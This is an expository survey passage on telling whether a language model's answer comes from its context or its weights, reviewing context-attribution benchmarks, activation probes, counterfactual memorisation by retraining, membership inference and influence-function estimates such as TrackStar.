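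## Experiments where the context repeats what the model already knows

Removing every copy of a fact from the context still leaves any copy in the model's weights. Measuring the overlap between context and weights requires two versions of a model, one that has learned the fact and one that hasn't. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller created such pairs for *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen texts.

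### A benchmark with passages from two corpora

Their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. Three come from the corpus the researchers used for fine-tuning and three from a corpus they left out. For each question, a search system found 500-token passages in both corpora that were close in meaning to the question and its correct answer. GPT-4o rated the ten best candidates from each corpus for relevance, and the researchers kept the top three from each. GPT-4o then joined the six passages, in random order, into one document that marks where each passage begins.

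Fine-tuning did teach the models the answers. Without any context, accuracy rose from 42.2 to 76.6 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8 to 96.8 per cent for Qwen3-8B. The third model was the larger Qwen3-32B. Trinh and colleagues scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley before and after fine-tuning, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

ranking consistency = ½A₁ + ¼A₂ + ⅛A₃ + …

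Here A₁ is 1 if both rankings have the same passage at the top and 0 otherwise, A₂ is the share of the top two passages they have in common, and so on. Agreement near the top therefore counts most.

| Ranking consistency | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

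The paper does not give the consistency expected from unrelated rankings. Two random orders of six passages share, on average, a fraction d/6 of their top d passages, so the expected consistency is about 0.31, or 0.33 if the formula extrapolates beyond the sixth passage. The lowest values in the table are therefore close to what shuffling the passages at random would produce.

A consistent ranking can still be wrong, so the researchers also tested the top k passages on each model before fine-tuning. They measured what share of the accuracy gained from the full context these passages provide on their own, and what share is lost when only these passages are removed. The geometric mean of the two shares was highest for TracLLM in seven of nine combinations of model and k. TracLLM's overall score, the harmonic mean of this geometric mean and ranking consistency, was between 0.40 and 0.47. Some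 of the shares may be imprecise. For Llama, all 18 shares for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the full context improved accuracy only slightly.

In the same test with Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages provided the whole gain by themselves, but removing them lost only 44 per cent of it. The other three passages could evidently supply much of the same information.

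### Separating the two sources

The last measure, source separation precision, is the share of passages that a method assigns to the right corpus. It covers only questions that, without context, the fine-tuned model answers correctly and the original model does not. The four methods produce numbers, so the researchers added rules for converting those numbers into labels. For these rules, they assumed that the weights already contain the information in a relevant passage if removing the passage hardly affects the answer.

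Under the rule for AttriBoT and TokenShapley, described earlier, a passage needs at least a sixth of the total score to count as in-context support. The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM divides each positive score by the highest one to get a ratio r. To count as in-context support, a passage needs r to be at least p(1 − r), where p measures how well the model recovers the answer with no context. If p is 1, r must be at least 0.5. Both rules always count the passage with the highest positive score as in-context support, even if the model did not need any of the six passages.

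Random guessing would give a precision of 0.5, because each question has three passages of each kind. The best method, TokenShapley on Llama, reached 0.52. A different cut-off would not have helped much, since the AUC was also close to 0.5 for every method on the two smaller models.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that these scores cannot separate knowledge in the context from knowledge in the weights. ContextCite still did well at the task it was designed for, which is predicting the effect of random deletions. Its LDS, which measures the accuracy of these predictions, was between 0.77 and 0.97 on three ordinary datasets. A score can therefore predict the effect of deletions accurately while carrying almost no information about which corpus a passage came from.

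### Why an accurate score could fail these tests

The labels record where a passage came from, not how the model produced its answer. Suppose a question needs two facts, one in passage A from the fine-tuning corpus and the other in passage B from the unseen corpus. After fine-tuning, the model can answer without A but still needs B, so a context-ablation score would be higher for B than for A. If each passage instead states the answer, the fine-tuned model needs neither, so both scores should be low even though the labels differ.

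WMDP-Cyber++ probably contains many cases of the second kind. GPT-4o selected both sets of passages for their relevance to the same question, and the prompt for the unseen corpus specified evidence that supports the correct answer. The filter for source separation then keeps only questions that the fine-tuned model can answer without context. An unseen passage that states the answer therefore repeats what this model knows as much as a training passage does. Even a method that measures the effect of every removal perfectly would probably have precision near 0.5.

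It is also not entirely clear what the model learned the answers from. The paper describes the questions and correct answers as drawn from the training set when it defines source separation. If fine-tuning included them, the model may have learned the answers directly rather than from the three passages labelled as being in the weights.

A similar objection applies to unstable rankings, because a contributive score should fall once the model knows the fact. Suppose removing a passage lowers the probability of an answer from 0.90 to 0.30 before fine-tuning and from 0.90 to 0.85 afterwards. The leave-one-out score falls from 0.60 to 0.05, and both values are correct. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM did fall after fine-tuning. When all six effects are small, minor differences in wording or sampling can decide their order. TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, but this is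 weak evidence in its favour because the method compares internal states and never removes text.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B was right 96.8 per cent of the time without context, so adding the passages could raise its accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. If they raised the original model's accuracy by more than that, the interaction between context and weights is negative, which means their contributions overlap. The experiment tests both models with and without the passages, as calculating the interaction requires, but the paper reports accuracy with context only through ratios, so readers can't work out the size of the interaction.

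Fine-tuning is also an imperfect substitute for pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and made three passes through one specialised corpus, whereas pretraining spreads facts over far more varied text. The "unseen" corpus was new only to the fine-tuning, and pretraining may already have covered some of its facts, given the original models' results of 42.2 and 53.8 per cent. Trinh and colleagues answer that public models rarely come with a record of their training data, and that fine-tuning at least lets experimenters confirm that a model has acquired the knowledge. They recommend repeating the test with other fine-tuning methods and settings.

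### The text's effect and the knowledge's role

The paper answers the objection that scores should fall by distinguishing the effect of a passage's text on the answer from the role of the knowledge the passage carries. Removing the passage measures only the text's effect. If scores reflect the role of the knowledge instead, a passage that supports the correct answer should keep a high score even when the model already knows the fact, because the passage still contributes.

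The researchers illustrate this with a question about pandas, a software library for handling data. A retrieved page correctly states that a certain command works in version 1. If the model already knew this, the page gets a low score, and a system that filters evidence by score could discard the text a user needs to check the answer.

The warning is sound, but the standard behind it is hard to reconcile with the paper's stated aim of measuring contributive attribution. If a passage deserves credit whether or not the model needed it, the credit is for supporting the answer, which is what corroborative attribution measures. The researchers test whether a passage is necessary by removing it and checking whether the answer becomes wrong. A passage whose content the model already knows would usually fail this test, but they apply it only to the original model. In effect, they define the knowledge's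 role as what the passage does for a model without the fact. This quantity, v(C) − v(0) in the bridge example, is meaningful, but an auditor cannot measure it on a finished model.

### Reading the source from internal states

Another approach leaves the context alone and looks for signs of the source inside the model, as Brink and colleagues did with a classifier trained on internal activations. They trained it on AttriWiki, a dataset they built from 20,000 Wikipedia pages, with between 24,000 and 28,000 examples for each of three models. A passage keeps the name being tested only if the model does not know it. In that case, the researchers deleted a different name so that a missing name would not reveal the label. The model then completed a sentence such as "The [description] is called ...".

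The classifier, or probe, combines activations from all the model's layers into a weighted average and applies a linear formula to it. On held-out pages, it scored 0.91 to 0.92 from the state at the first word of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 from the state at the last token of the name. Some of that score comes from the passages' wording, since classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. Well-known facts tend to appear in broader encyclopaedic language, for example about countries and nationalities.

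The probe also worked on other data without retraining. It was right for 92 to 99.6 per cent of SQuAD questions, whose answers are in a supplied paragraph, and for 95.5 to 99.6 per cent of WebQuestions, which come without one. A probe that only detected whether a paragraph was present would also do well on both, so Brink and colleagues paired known facts with irrelevant paragraphs. The probe still attributed 92 per cent of those answers to the weights. When the irrelevant paragraph contained the words of the answer, accuracy fell to 72 per cent, and a more complex version fell to 54 per cent, close to chance.

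Conflicts between sources provide a further test, because the answer shows which source the model followed. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024) first asks a model for a fact, then asks again after a statement that contradicts its answer. If the model adopts the new answer, the paper labels the source as context, and if the model keeps the old one, as parametric. On such data, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for a probe trained on conflicts. For Mistral, the AttriWiki probe scored 0.84 on geography but only 0.37 on corporate facts, such as who owns a product, which AttriWiki hardly covers.

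None of these tests shows what the probe measures when the context and the model's memory supply the same answer. Brink and colleagues tested the probe on such questions from SQuAD, and it attributed 87.1 per cent of the answers to the context. They argue that the probe therefore does more than detect whether the model has stored the fact. But in AttriWiki, the label is always "contextual" when the name appears in the passage, so the probe may partly respond to the name's presence. The drop in accuracy with misleading paragraphs also suggests this. Afendulev and colleagues left open a similar question about a model's own reports of its source.

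The probe was trained only on examples that each had one available source, so the probability it calculates before assigning a label may not measure mixed reliance. A probability of 0.5 could mean that the model drew on both sources or that the example resembles neither kind of training case. Using the probability to measure mixture would require examples in which the true mixture is known.

The probe and a context-ablation score can also disagree when both are correct. If the context repeats a fact the model already knows, the probe may label the answer "contextual" even though deleting the context barely changes that answer. The probe's label, if correct, identifies the source the model used, while the ablation score shows whether the model could have answered without the context.

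### Separate scores for context and memory

Islam and colleagues prove that a single number for "context or memory" cannot represent mixed reliance. Suppose a one-dimensional probe measures c − p, where c and p are the strengths of the context and of parametric knowledge in a model's internal state. The probe gives zero both when the two sources strongly support the same answer (c = p = 0.9) and when they hardly matter (c = p = 0.1).

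Their remedy is a rank-2 subspace, a plane inside the larger space of the model's internal states, with one direction for each source. To find it, they give the model the same question and context but tell it to ignore the context, use only the context, or consider it. They copy parts of the internal state from one run into another, and adjust the two directions until copying along one produces the answer from memory and copying along the other produces the answer from the context. They force the directions to be perpendicular so that each source can be measured separately.

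They applied this to three models and four question datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B, the context reading was higher on the two datasets made up mostly of conflicts, and the parametric reading was higher on the other two, which rely more on common sense and contain more cases of agreement. They conclude that models rely more on the context when the two sources conflict and more on parametric knowledge when the sources support each other.

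The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 87.1 per cent that the AttriWiki probe attributed to the context. The studies used different questions, and a SQuAD question prompts the model to find a name in a paragraph, while a common-sense question may not. *Task Matters* (2026) also found that how models resolve conflicts between context and memory depends on the task. But the two methods may instead measure different things, and neither study has an independent record of which source the model used when the context and the model's memory agreed.

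A check with varying amounts of context shows how hard the readings are to interpret as shares:

| Context supplied | Context reading | Parametric reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| First 50 tokens | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The context reading rises as expected, but it does not start at zero. The parametric reading falls and then recovers, even though the weights don't change. With the full context, both readings are high, which a two-way label could not show. The scaled contributions described earlier also hide this, because they always add up to 1. For example, readings of 0.87 and 0.85 become 0.51 and 0.49, and so would readings a tenth as large.

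Interventions give better evidence that the directions matter. When the researchers set the strengths, the model's answer matched the one it gave under the corresponding instruction in 83 to 96 per cent of cases. They also regenerated 450 responses from Llama, 243 of which originally contained unsupported claims, as judged by a larger model. Reducing the parametric strength lowered this to 202, and increasing the context strength as well lowered it to 193. An earlier method that does not use these directions had a larger net reduction, of 73. The researchers acknowledge that their parametric direction is not the only cause of such errors.

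### How training data shapes the choice between sources

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied why a model sometimes follows its context and sometimes its memory. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, they trained small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. They tested whether a model could recall a person's details, whether it could read the details of someone it had never seen from the context, and which it followed when a biography in the context contradicted its memory.

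When each training document described a person once, the models learned to recall facts from training but not to use facts given in the context. When documents repeated each person's details in different words, the models learned both, because the second mention can be predicted from the first. But these models followed the context whenever it contradicted a fact they had learned, even one they had learned with high confidence.

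The researchers next replaced 1 per cent of the details in the first mentions with wrong ones, which made copying from the context slightly unreliable. As recall improved, the models came to rely on memory over the context. They also lost much of their ability to use the context, and by the end of training gave the right answer for only 31.5 per cent of the details of unseen people. Making some people much more common than others in the training data raised this to 84.0 per cent, because the models could not rely on remembering the rare people and still benefited from reading the context. These models tended to rely on memory for common people and on the context for rare ones, sometimes even when they could recall the rare person's details unaided.

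Real models show some of the same pattern. In Pythia, whose developers published versions from throughout its training, the use of context emerged before recall, and the preference in conflicts shifted towards memory over time. Since nobody varied Pythia's training data, this agreement is only correlational. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, then reversed the preference:

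| Answers given when the sources conflict | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, from memory | 86.8% | 18.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B, from the context | 5.3% | 77.7% |
| Olmo-7B, from memory | 55.1% | 21.4% |
| Olmo-7B, from the context | 38.9% | 71.6% |

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026), a wider comparison of 27 models, also found that post-training strengthens a preference, in this case for documents' claims over users' claims. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a swap score measured on one version of a model holds for the next, even if both versions store the same fact.

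These preferences were measured when the context conflicted with what the model knew, so they do not establish which source a model uses when the two agree. They do suggest another possible explanation for the unstable rankings in WMDP-Cyber++. In Kim and colleagues' synthetic experiments, only 500 further training steps on data about 1,000 people could change how much a model relied on the context. Fine-tuning on a cybersecurity corpus might similarly have changed the models' general reliance on context while teaching them the answers. Trinh and colleagues report no control model fine-tuned on unrelated text. If such a model's rankings changed just as much, new knowledge of the answers could not be the main reason.

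## Retraining experiments on counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation measures what a single document adds to a model's weights by comparing models trained with and without it. The fine-tuned models that Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested show only the effect of a whole corpus.

### From memorised labels to memorised documents

This comparison comes from research on classifiers, which are models that assign a label such as "bird" to a picture. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined how far a training procedure memorises the label yᵢ of an example xᵢ in a dataset S:

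mem(i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without example i)

Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. If 95 per cent of models trained with a photograph label it correctly, and 20 per cent of models trained without it do so, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

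Feldman wanted to explain why accurate classifiers memorise even unusual and mislabelled examples. Many datasets have a long tail of rare types, such as a bird species that appears in only one photograph. The training procedure can't distinguish a single example of a type that will recur from an outlier, so it has to memorise both to do well on the rare types that recur. In Feldman's calculation for a typical long-tailed dataset of 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent are the only one of their type, and failing to fit them raises the error rate by about 7 percentage points.

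Measuring this score directly for 50,000 examples, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained a few thousand models on random subsets of the data. Each example is in some subsets and missing from others, so every model provides evidence about every example. ContextCite later applied the same idea to sentences in a context.

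To save compute, Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This failed completely to detect memorised examples, which suggests that most of the memorisation happens in the earlier layers.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the subset method to text. They define the counterfactual memorisation of a document x as:

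mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

S is a random subset of the dataset, A(S) is a model trained on S, and E is the average over subsets and training runs. M is the per-token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's most probable next token, given the true preceding text, is the correct one.

Counterfactual influence makes the same comparison on another text, x′:

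infl(x ⇒ x′) = E[M(A(S), x′) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x′) | x not in S]

Counterfactual memorisation is therefore a document's influence on itself.

### Scores from 400 models

Zhang and colleagues used three datasets: news articles from RealNews, web pages from C4 and English Wikipedia articles from Wiki40B. From each, they took the first 2²¹ documents, or about 2.1 million. They then trained 400 models per dataset, each with about 112 million weights. Every model made 60 passes, or epochs, through its own random quarter of the documents. Each document was thus in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. Its score is the difference between the two groups' average accuracy. These are some of the scores for RealNews:

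| Document | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|
| A report on job discrimination, printed in capital letters | 0.65 |
| A ceremonial statement in English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| A recipe for pork and noodle soup | 0.58 |
| A news report about a Texas student's suspension | 0.28 |
| A notice of new share options, written from a template | 0.04 |

Models trained on the report in capitals predicted its tokens with an accuracy about 65 percentage points higher than models that were not. Text with unusual formatting or a mixture of languages scored highest, followed by news reports of specific events. Among websites, scores were high for the United Nations Digital Library, which has many multilingual documents, and lower for a commentary site that often quotes other news outlets.

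A score of 0.28 is easier to judge against the average. Feldman showed that the average memorisation score equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. The RealNews models had an accuracy of 47.6 per cent on their training articles and 31.1 per cent on new ones, so their average score should be about 0.165. The reported distribution fits this estimate. The score never rose above 0.2 during training for 85 per cent of the articles, and it stayed below 0.1 for only 0.5 per cent. A score of 0.15 is therefore ordinary for these models, and the options notice is unusual because including it in the training data made so little difference.

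A document can score low because models predict it well without training on it, or because they barely learn it even with training. In an invented example, two documents both score 0.04. The first has routine wording, so models predict 95 per cent of its tokens after training on it and 91 per cent otherwise. The second is so garbled that models hardly learn it even after 60 epochs, and the figures are 10 and 6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of document, with the highest scores at intermediate difficulty. Reporting both average accuracies as well as their difference would distinguish the two.

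### Why copies lower the score

Copies of a document elsewhere in the training data also produce low scores. Zhang and colleagues searched RealNews for near-duplicates, which they defined as articles with an edit similarity above 0.7. About 38,000 of the 2 million articles had at least one. Among these, the correlation between an article's score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

The design explains the direction of this result. Models that missed one copy had often seen another, so they could predict the text too. Suppose that seeing any one copy teaches a model the text completely. A document with m copies then keeps the following share of the score it would have if it were unique:

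| Number of copies, m | Removing one copy from the full dataset | Training on random halves | Training on random quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

If a text appears m times in the training data, each copy's share of the credit is the probability that a model trained without that copy was also trained without the others. This is 0.75^(m−1) when each model is trained on a random quarter of the data. Random subsets therefore give duplicates some credit, as ContextCite does, but the credit shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows.

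Zhang and colleagues wanted the score to behave this way because they aimed to separate rare information from common knowledge. For an auditor, the score has the same drawback as a leave-one-out score when sources overlap. Each of the thousands of documents that name Paris as the capital of France could score near zero, even though the model learned the answer from them.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of near-duplicate records by creating them. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 came from 100 questions, each with its original answer and four versions in which one token was different.

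The researchers measured influence as the fall in a model's loss, an error measure based on log-probability. A record's influence on itself averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. But when the researchers gave only the questions to a model trained on all the records, its answers resembled the training text about five times as closely for records with near-duplicates as for unique ones.

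The influence fell to 35 per cent of the value for unique records. If one version had taught the model everything, it would have fallen to about 6 per cent, as in the table. Each further version probably kept improving the prediction, and a model can learn the altered token only from the exact version that contains it.

Meeus and colleagues recommend looking at the influence of every training record on a text, not just the text's influence on itself. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. A ratio close to 1 suggests that the influence may be split among copies. In a test on ordinary photographs, among images with above-average influence on themselves, the one with the lowest ratio had an obvious near-duplicate. Training on the near-duplicate helped as much as training on the image itself, with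 influences of 0.6681 and 0.6680.

### Influence on other documents

Zhang and colleagues used the same 400 models to trace information from training articles to articles that no model had trained on. These pairs come from RealNews:

| Relation between the two articles | Influence on the new article | Memorisation of the training article |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text at nearly the same web address | 0.378 | 0.378 |
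| Almost identical reports of a book by Pope Benedict | 0.121 | 0.165 |
| Reports of one ice hockey game, worded slightly differently | 0.067 | 0.144 |
| Reports of one turkey recall, one of them far more detailed | 0.036 | 0.209 |

The two values in the first row are equal because the models are predicting the same words. Influence falls as the documents share less wording, and when it was below 0.02 the researchers could see no relation between them. Most new articles received almost no influence from any single training article, since models predict them from patterns that many documents share.

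A highly memorised document doesn't necessarily influence others. The largest influences fell sharply for training articles with memorisation scores above 0.4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of these are low-quality texts that don't help predict other documents. There may also be no related article among the new ones.

All the strong influences in these examples involve overlapping text. This limits what the examples show about factual answers, because a model may learn a fact in one wording and state it in another. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would also show strong influence between documents that share a meaning but no wording. They propose testing this with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles.

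They also measured influence on 24,576 texts written by Grover, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on the whole of RealNews. The largest influences were about half as large as those on real articles. These scores are based on how well the small models predict Grover's text. They are only indirect evidence of which articles led Grover to write it, because nobody retrained Grover without those articles.

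### A score for a training procedure

The Grover case is an extreme example of a limitation of all these scores. Counterfactual memorisation is an average over many training runs, so it describes how much a training procedure tends to memorise a document, but an auditor usually wants to know about one deployed model. A score of 0.3 could mean that every model gains 30 percentage points of accuracy from seeing the document, or that half of them gain 60 points and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, the deployed model could belong to either half.

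Zhang and colleagues rejected comparing a single pair of models because chance differences between training runs are too large relative to the effect of one document, although such a comparison would seem closer to what the auditor wants. *TRAP* (2026) makes the same point about two models trained in the same way on a random split of the data. The difference between them is right on average, but for any one pair it also reflects chance in the split and in training.

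The rankings of documents become stable as the number of models grows. Zhang and colleagues compared rankings from separate groups of models and found close to perfect agreement with 96 models per group. Rankings from 192 models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with those from all 400, although the overlap between the two sets inflates this figure. Stable rankings show that the average across models is reliable, but that average doesn't measure memorisation in any one model.

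In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) show how much single models can vary. Membership inference means guessing whether a document was in a model's training data. Their method compares the document's loss under the tested model with its losses under models trained with and without the document. When they repeated the test on models with 140 million weights, the probability of a correct guess was close to one half for many training documents, with an average standard deviation of 0.143. The guess could therefore change with the order in which the model had read its data.

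The average also depends on the size of the subsets. A deployed model has trained on all the data, including every other copy of a document, while Zhang and colleagues' models each trained on only a quarter. Feldman and Zhang note that larger subsets bring the score closer to the effect of removing one example from the full dataset. They used 70 per cent of the data as a compromise, so that enough models were still trained without each example. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) draws new training sets from a known distribution instead of resampling a fixed collection. An experimenter can do this with artificial data but not with the web.

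An auditor could make the score more specific to the deployed model by replacing the first average in the formula with that model's own accuracy on the document. The auditor would still subtract the average accuracy of models trained without the document, and would therefore need the training data and enough computing power to train those models by the same procedure.

### Fewer epochs and larger models

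Zhang and colleagues trained their small models for sixty epochs so that the models would fit the data well enough to study memorisation. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once. Accuracy on new text began to fall after about five epochs, while memorisation kept growing. For 59 per cent of RealNews articles, the score rose at every stage the researchers checked. The size of the scores is therefore a poor guide to memorisation in a model trained for one epoch, even if unusual documents still rank highest.

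Hayes and colleagues worked at a larger scale, training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on random halves of up to 100 million C4 documents. They measured membership inference rather than memorisation scores, but both depend on the difference between models trained with and without a document. A model with 44 million weights trained for one epoch had a membership inference AUC of 0.620. Training it for two epochs on half as many documents, which kept the total amount of training the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. For a model with 140 million weights, training for ten epochs raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

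The effect of model size was less regular. When the number of training documents was fixed, membership was easier to detect in larger models. When the data grew in proportion to model size, as is common in practice, the AUC was 0.699 for 85 million weights and 0.553 for about 1 billion, with no steady trend in between. Size alone is therefore not enough to extrapolate from Zhang and colleagues' models.

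Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with up to 8 billion weights, about 70 times as many as Zhang and colleagues' models. Training hundreds of models that size would be very expensive, so they inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data for a single run, randomly assigning each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. They trained a second model on the same corpus without the insertions. Comparing texts with different numbers of copies gives the average effect of repetition, but not a score for each document. They also ran each combination of model size, corpus size and data only once, so the main experiment does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

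In these models, more copies led to more memorisation, the reverse of the pattern in RealNews. The results are compatible because Wei and colleagues compare a text that appears many times with one that never appears, while Zhang and colleagues remove one copy and may leave the others. Similarly, masking every copy of a fact in a context removes the fact, while masking only one region may leave other copies visible.

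The same number of copies had a weaker effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The larger models memorised texts after fewer repetitions. On some test sets, a single copy raised the accuracy of models trained on 100 billion tokens, so memorisation does not require 60 epochs.

Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the inserted texts, which helps show whether a text can influence a model without sharing its wording. Models trained on paraphrased biographies could still supply personal details. At high repetition, the 8-billion-weight model did so from a name alone more accurately than the model trained on exact copies. However, training on paraphrased questions from a multiple-choice test did not help the models answer the original questions. Whether a paraphrase counts as a copy therefore depends on the kind of text and the test used.

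The position of a text in training mattered too. Six models with 1 billion weights were trained on the inserted texts only during a particular part of the run. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter left no measurable memorisation by the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter had a stronger effect than texts spread over the whole run. Averaging over runs that shuffle the documents would hide this difference, but a deployed model has been trained on its data in one order.

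## Estimates of training-data influence without retraining

An auditor with one deployed model cannot train a new one for every document that might matter. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, use the finished model's gradients to estimate the effect of leaving a document out of training. The auditor still needs the model's weights and training data, but not the computing power for hundreds of training runs.

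### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the weights θ* that make the average loss over N training examples as small as possible. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the influence function by giving one example, z, a little extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 0 gives the original model. Setting it to −1/N cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z. The rest of the derivation takes four steps:

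1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so (1/N) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.
3. Solving for the movement of the weights gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).
4. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a query q gives the movement of that loss: dL(q)/dε = −∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

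Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the estimated change in the loss on the query is:

influence of z on q = (1/N) ∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

A positive value means that the loss would rise without z, so z supported the model's answer.

In an invented example, a model has a single weight and learns to predict the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is the average, 3, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula estimates that removing it would change the weight by −3/4, to 2.25. The correct new weight is 2, the average of the other three numbers. The estimate is off because the formula extrapolates linearly from ε = 0 to ε = −1/4. With 1,000 numbers, the estimated change would be within 0.1 per cent of the true change.

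The inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the average training loss rises when each weight changes. Suppose a model has two weights and both gradients are (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 + 1 = 2. If the Hessian has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, including its inverse changes the product to 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. The first weight contributes only 0.01 because moving it would raise the average loss much more than moving the second.

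The linear approximation also leaves out interactions between documents. It estimates the effect of removing two documents as the sum of their separate estimates, so it understates their joint effect when their content overlaps.

### What the estimate measures in a large network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Large networks usually violate all three assumptions. They have many equally good minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian can then have flat or downward-curving directions, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes make the formula undefined. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

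Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a related matrix that never curves downwards, the Gauss–Newton matrix, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal. This step, called damping, makes the inverse exist. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses both changes for language models. But the result no longer estimates what retraining would do. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divide the discrepancy into five parts:

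| Part | Retraining without the example | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Starts from random weights | Starts from the trained weights |
| Damping | Lets the weights move freely | Penalises movement away from the trained weights |
| Unfinished training | Can also fit the other examples better | Leaves out the effect of further training |
| Linearisation | Gives the full effect | Follows a straight line |
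| Solver | Needs no Hessian | Approximates the product with the inverse Hessian |

Across tasks that included image classification and language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the discrepancy. The last two, which are true approximation errors, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that the estimate gives an accurate answer to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. For the removal of z, it is the set of weights that minimises:

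(1/N) Σᵢ D(new prediction on zᵢ, old prediction on zᵢ) − (1/N) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − trained weights‖²

D is the Bregman divergence, which grows as the new predictions move away from the old ones. The formula describes how the finished model would change if it were made worse at predicting z while its other predictions and its weights stayed as close as possible to the originals.

This quantity has an advantage for an auditor because it concerns the deployed model, whereas counterfactual influence by retraining is an average over many possible models. It is less useful for deciding whether to delete a document before the next training run, since a new model would start from random weights and might learn the same thing from other documents. Bae and colleagues consider the quantity good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples.

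### TrackStar and the search through 160 billion tokens

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method uses a much simpler approximation. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights on the English part of C4, a collection of 365 million web passages with 160 billion tokens. For each of thousands of answers, they searched all of this text for influential passages. Earlier studies of models as large as the 8-billion-weight one had searched only a small part of the training data, for fewer than 100 answers.

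TrackStar computes a gradient for each passage and compresses it to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. It corrects for curvature and gives less weight to directions that all the test questions share, such as those that come from the wording of the question template. It then scales every gradient to the same length and takes the dot product of the passage's gradient and the query's. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes.

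Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages tended to rank first because their gradients were large. The scaling also makes a TrackStar score a cosine, not an estimated change in loss or probability. The score can rank passages for one answer, but a score of 0.2 does not mean the same as a counterfactual memorisation of 0.2.

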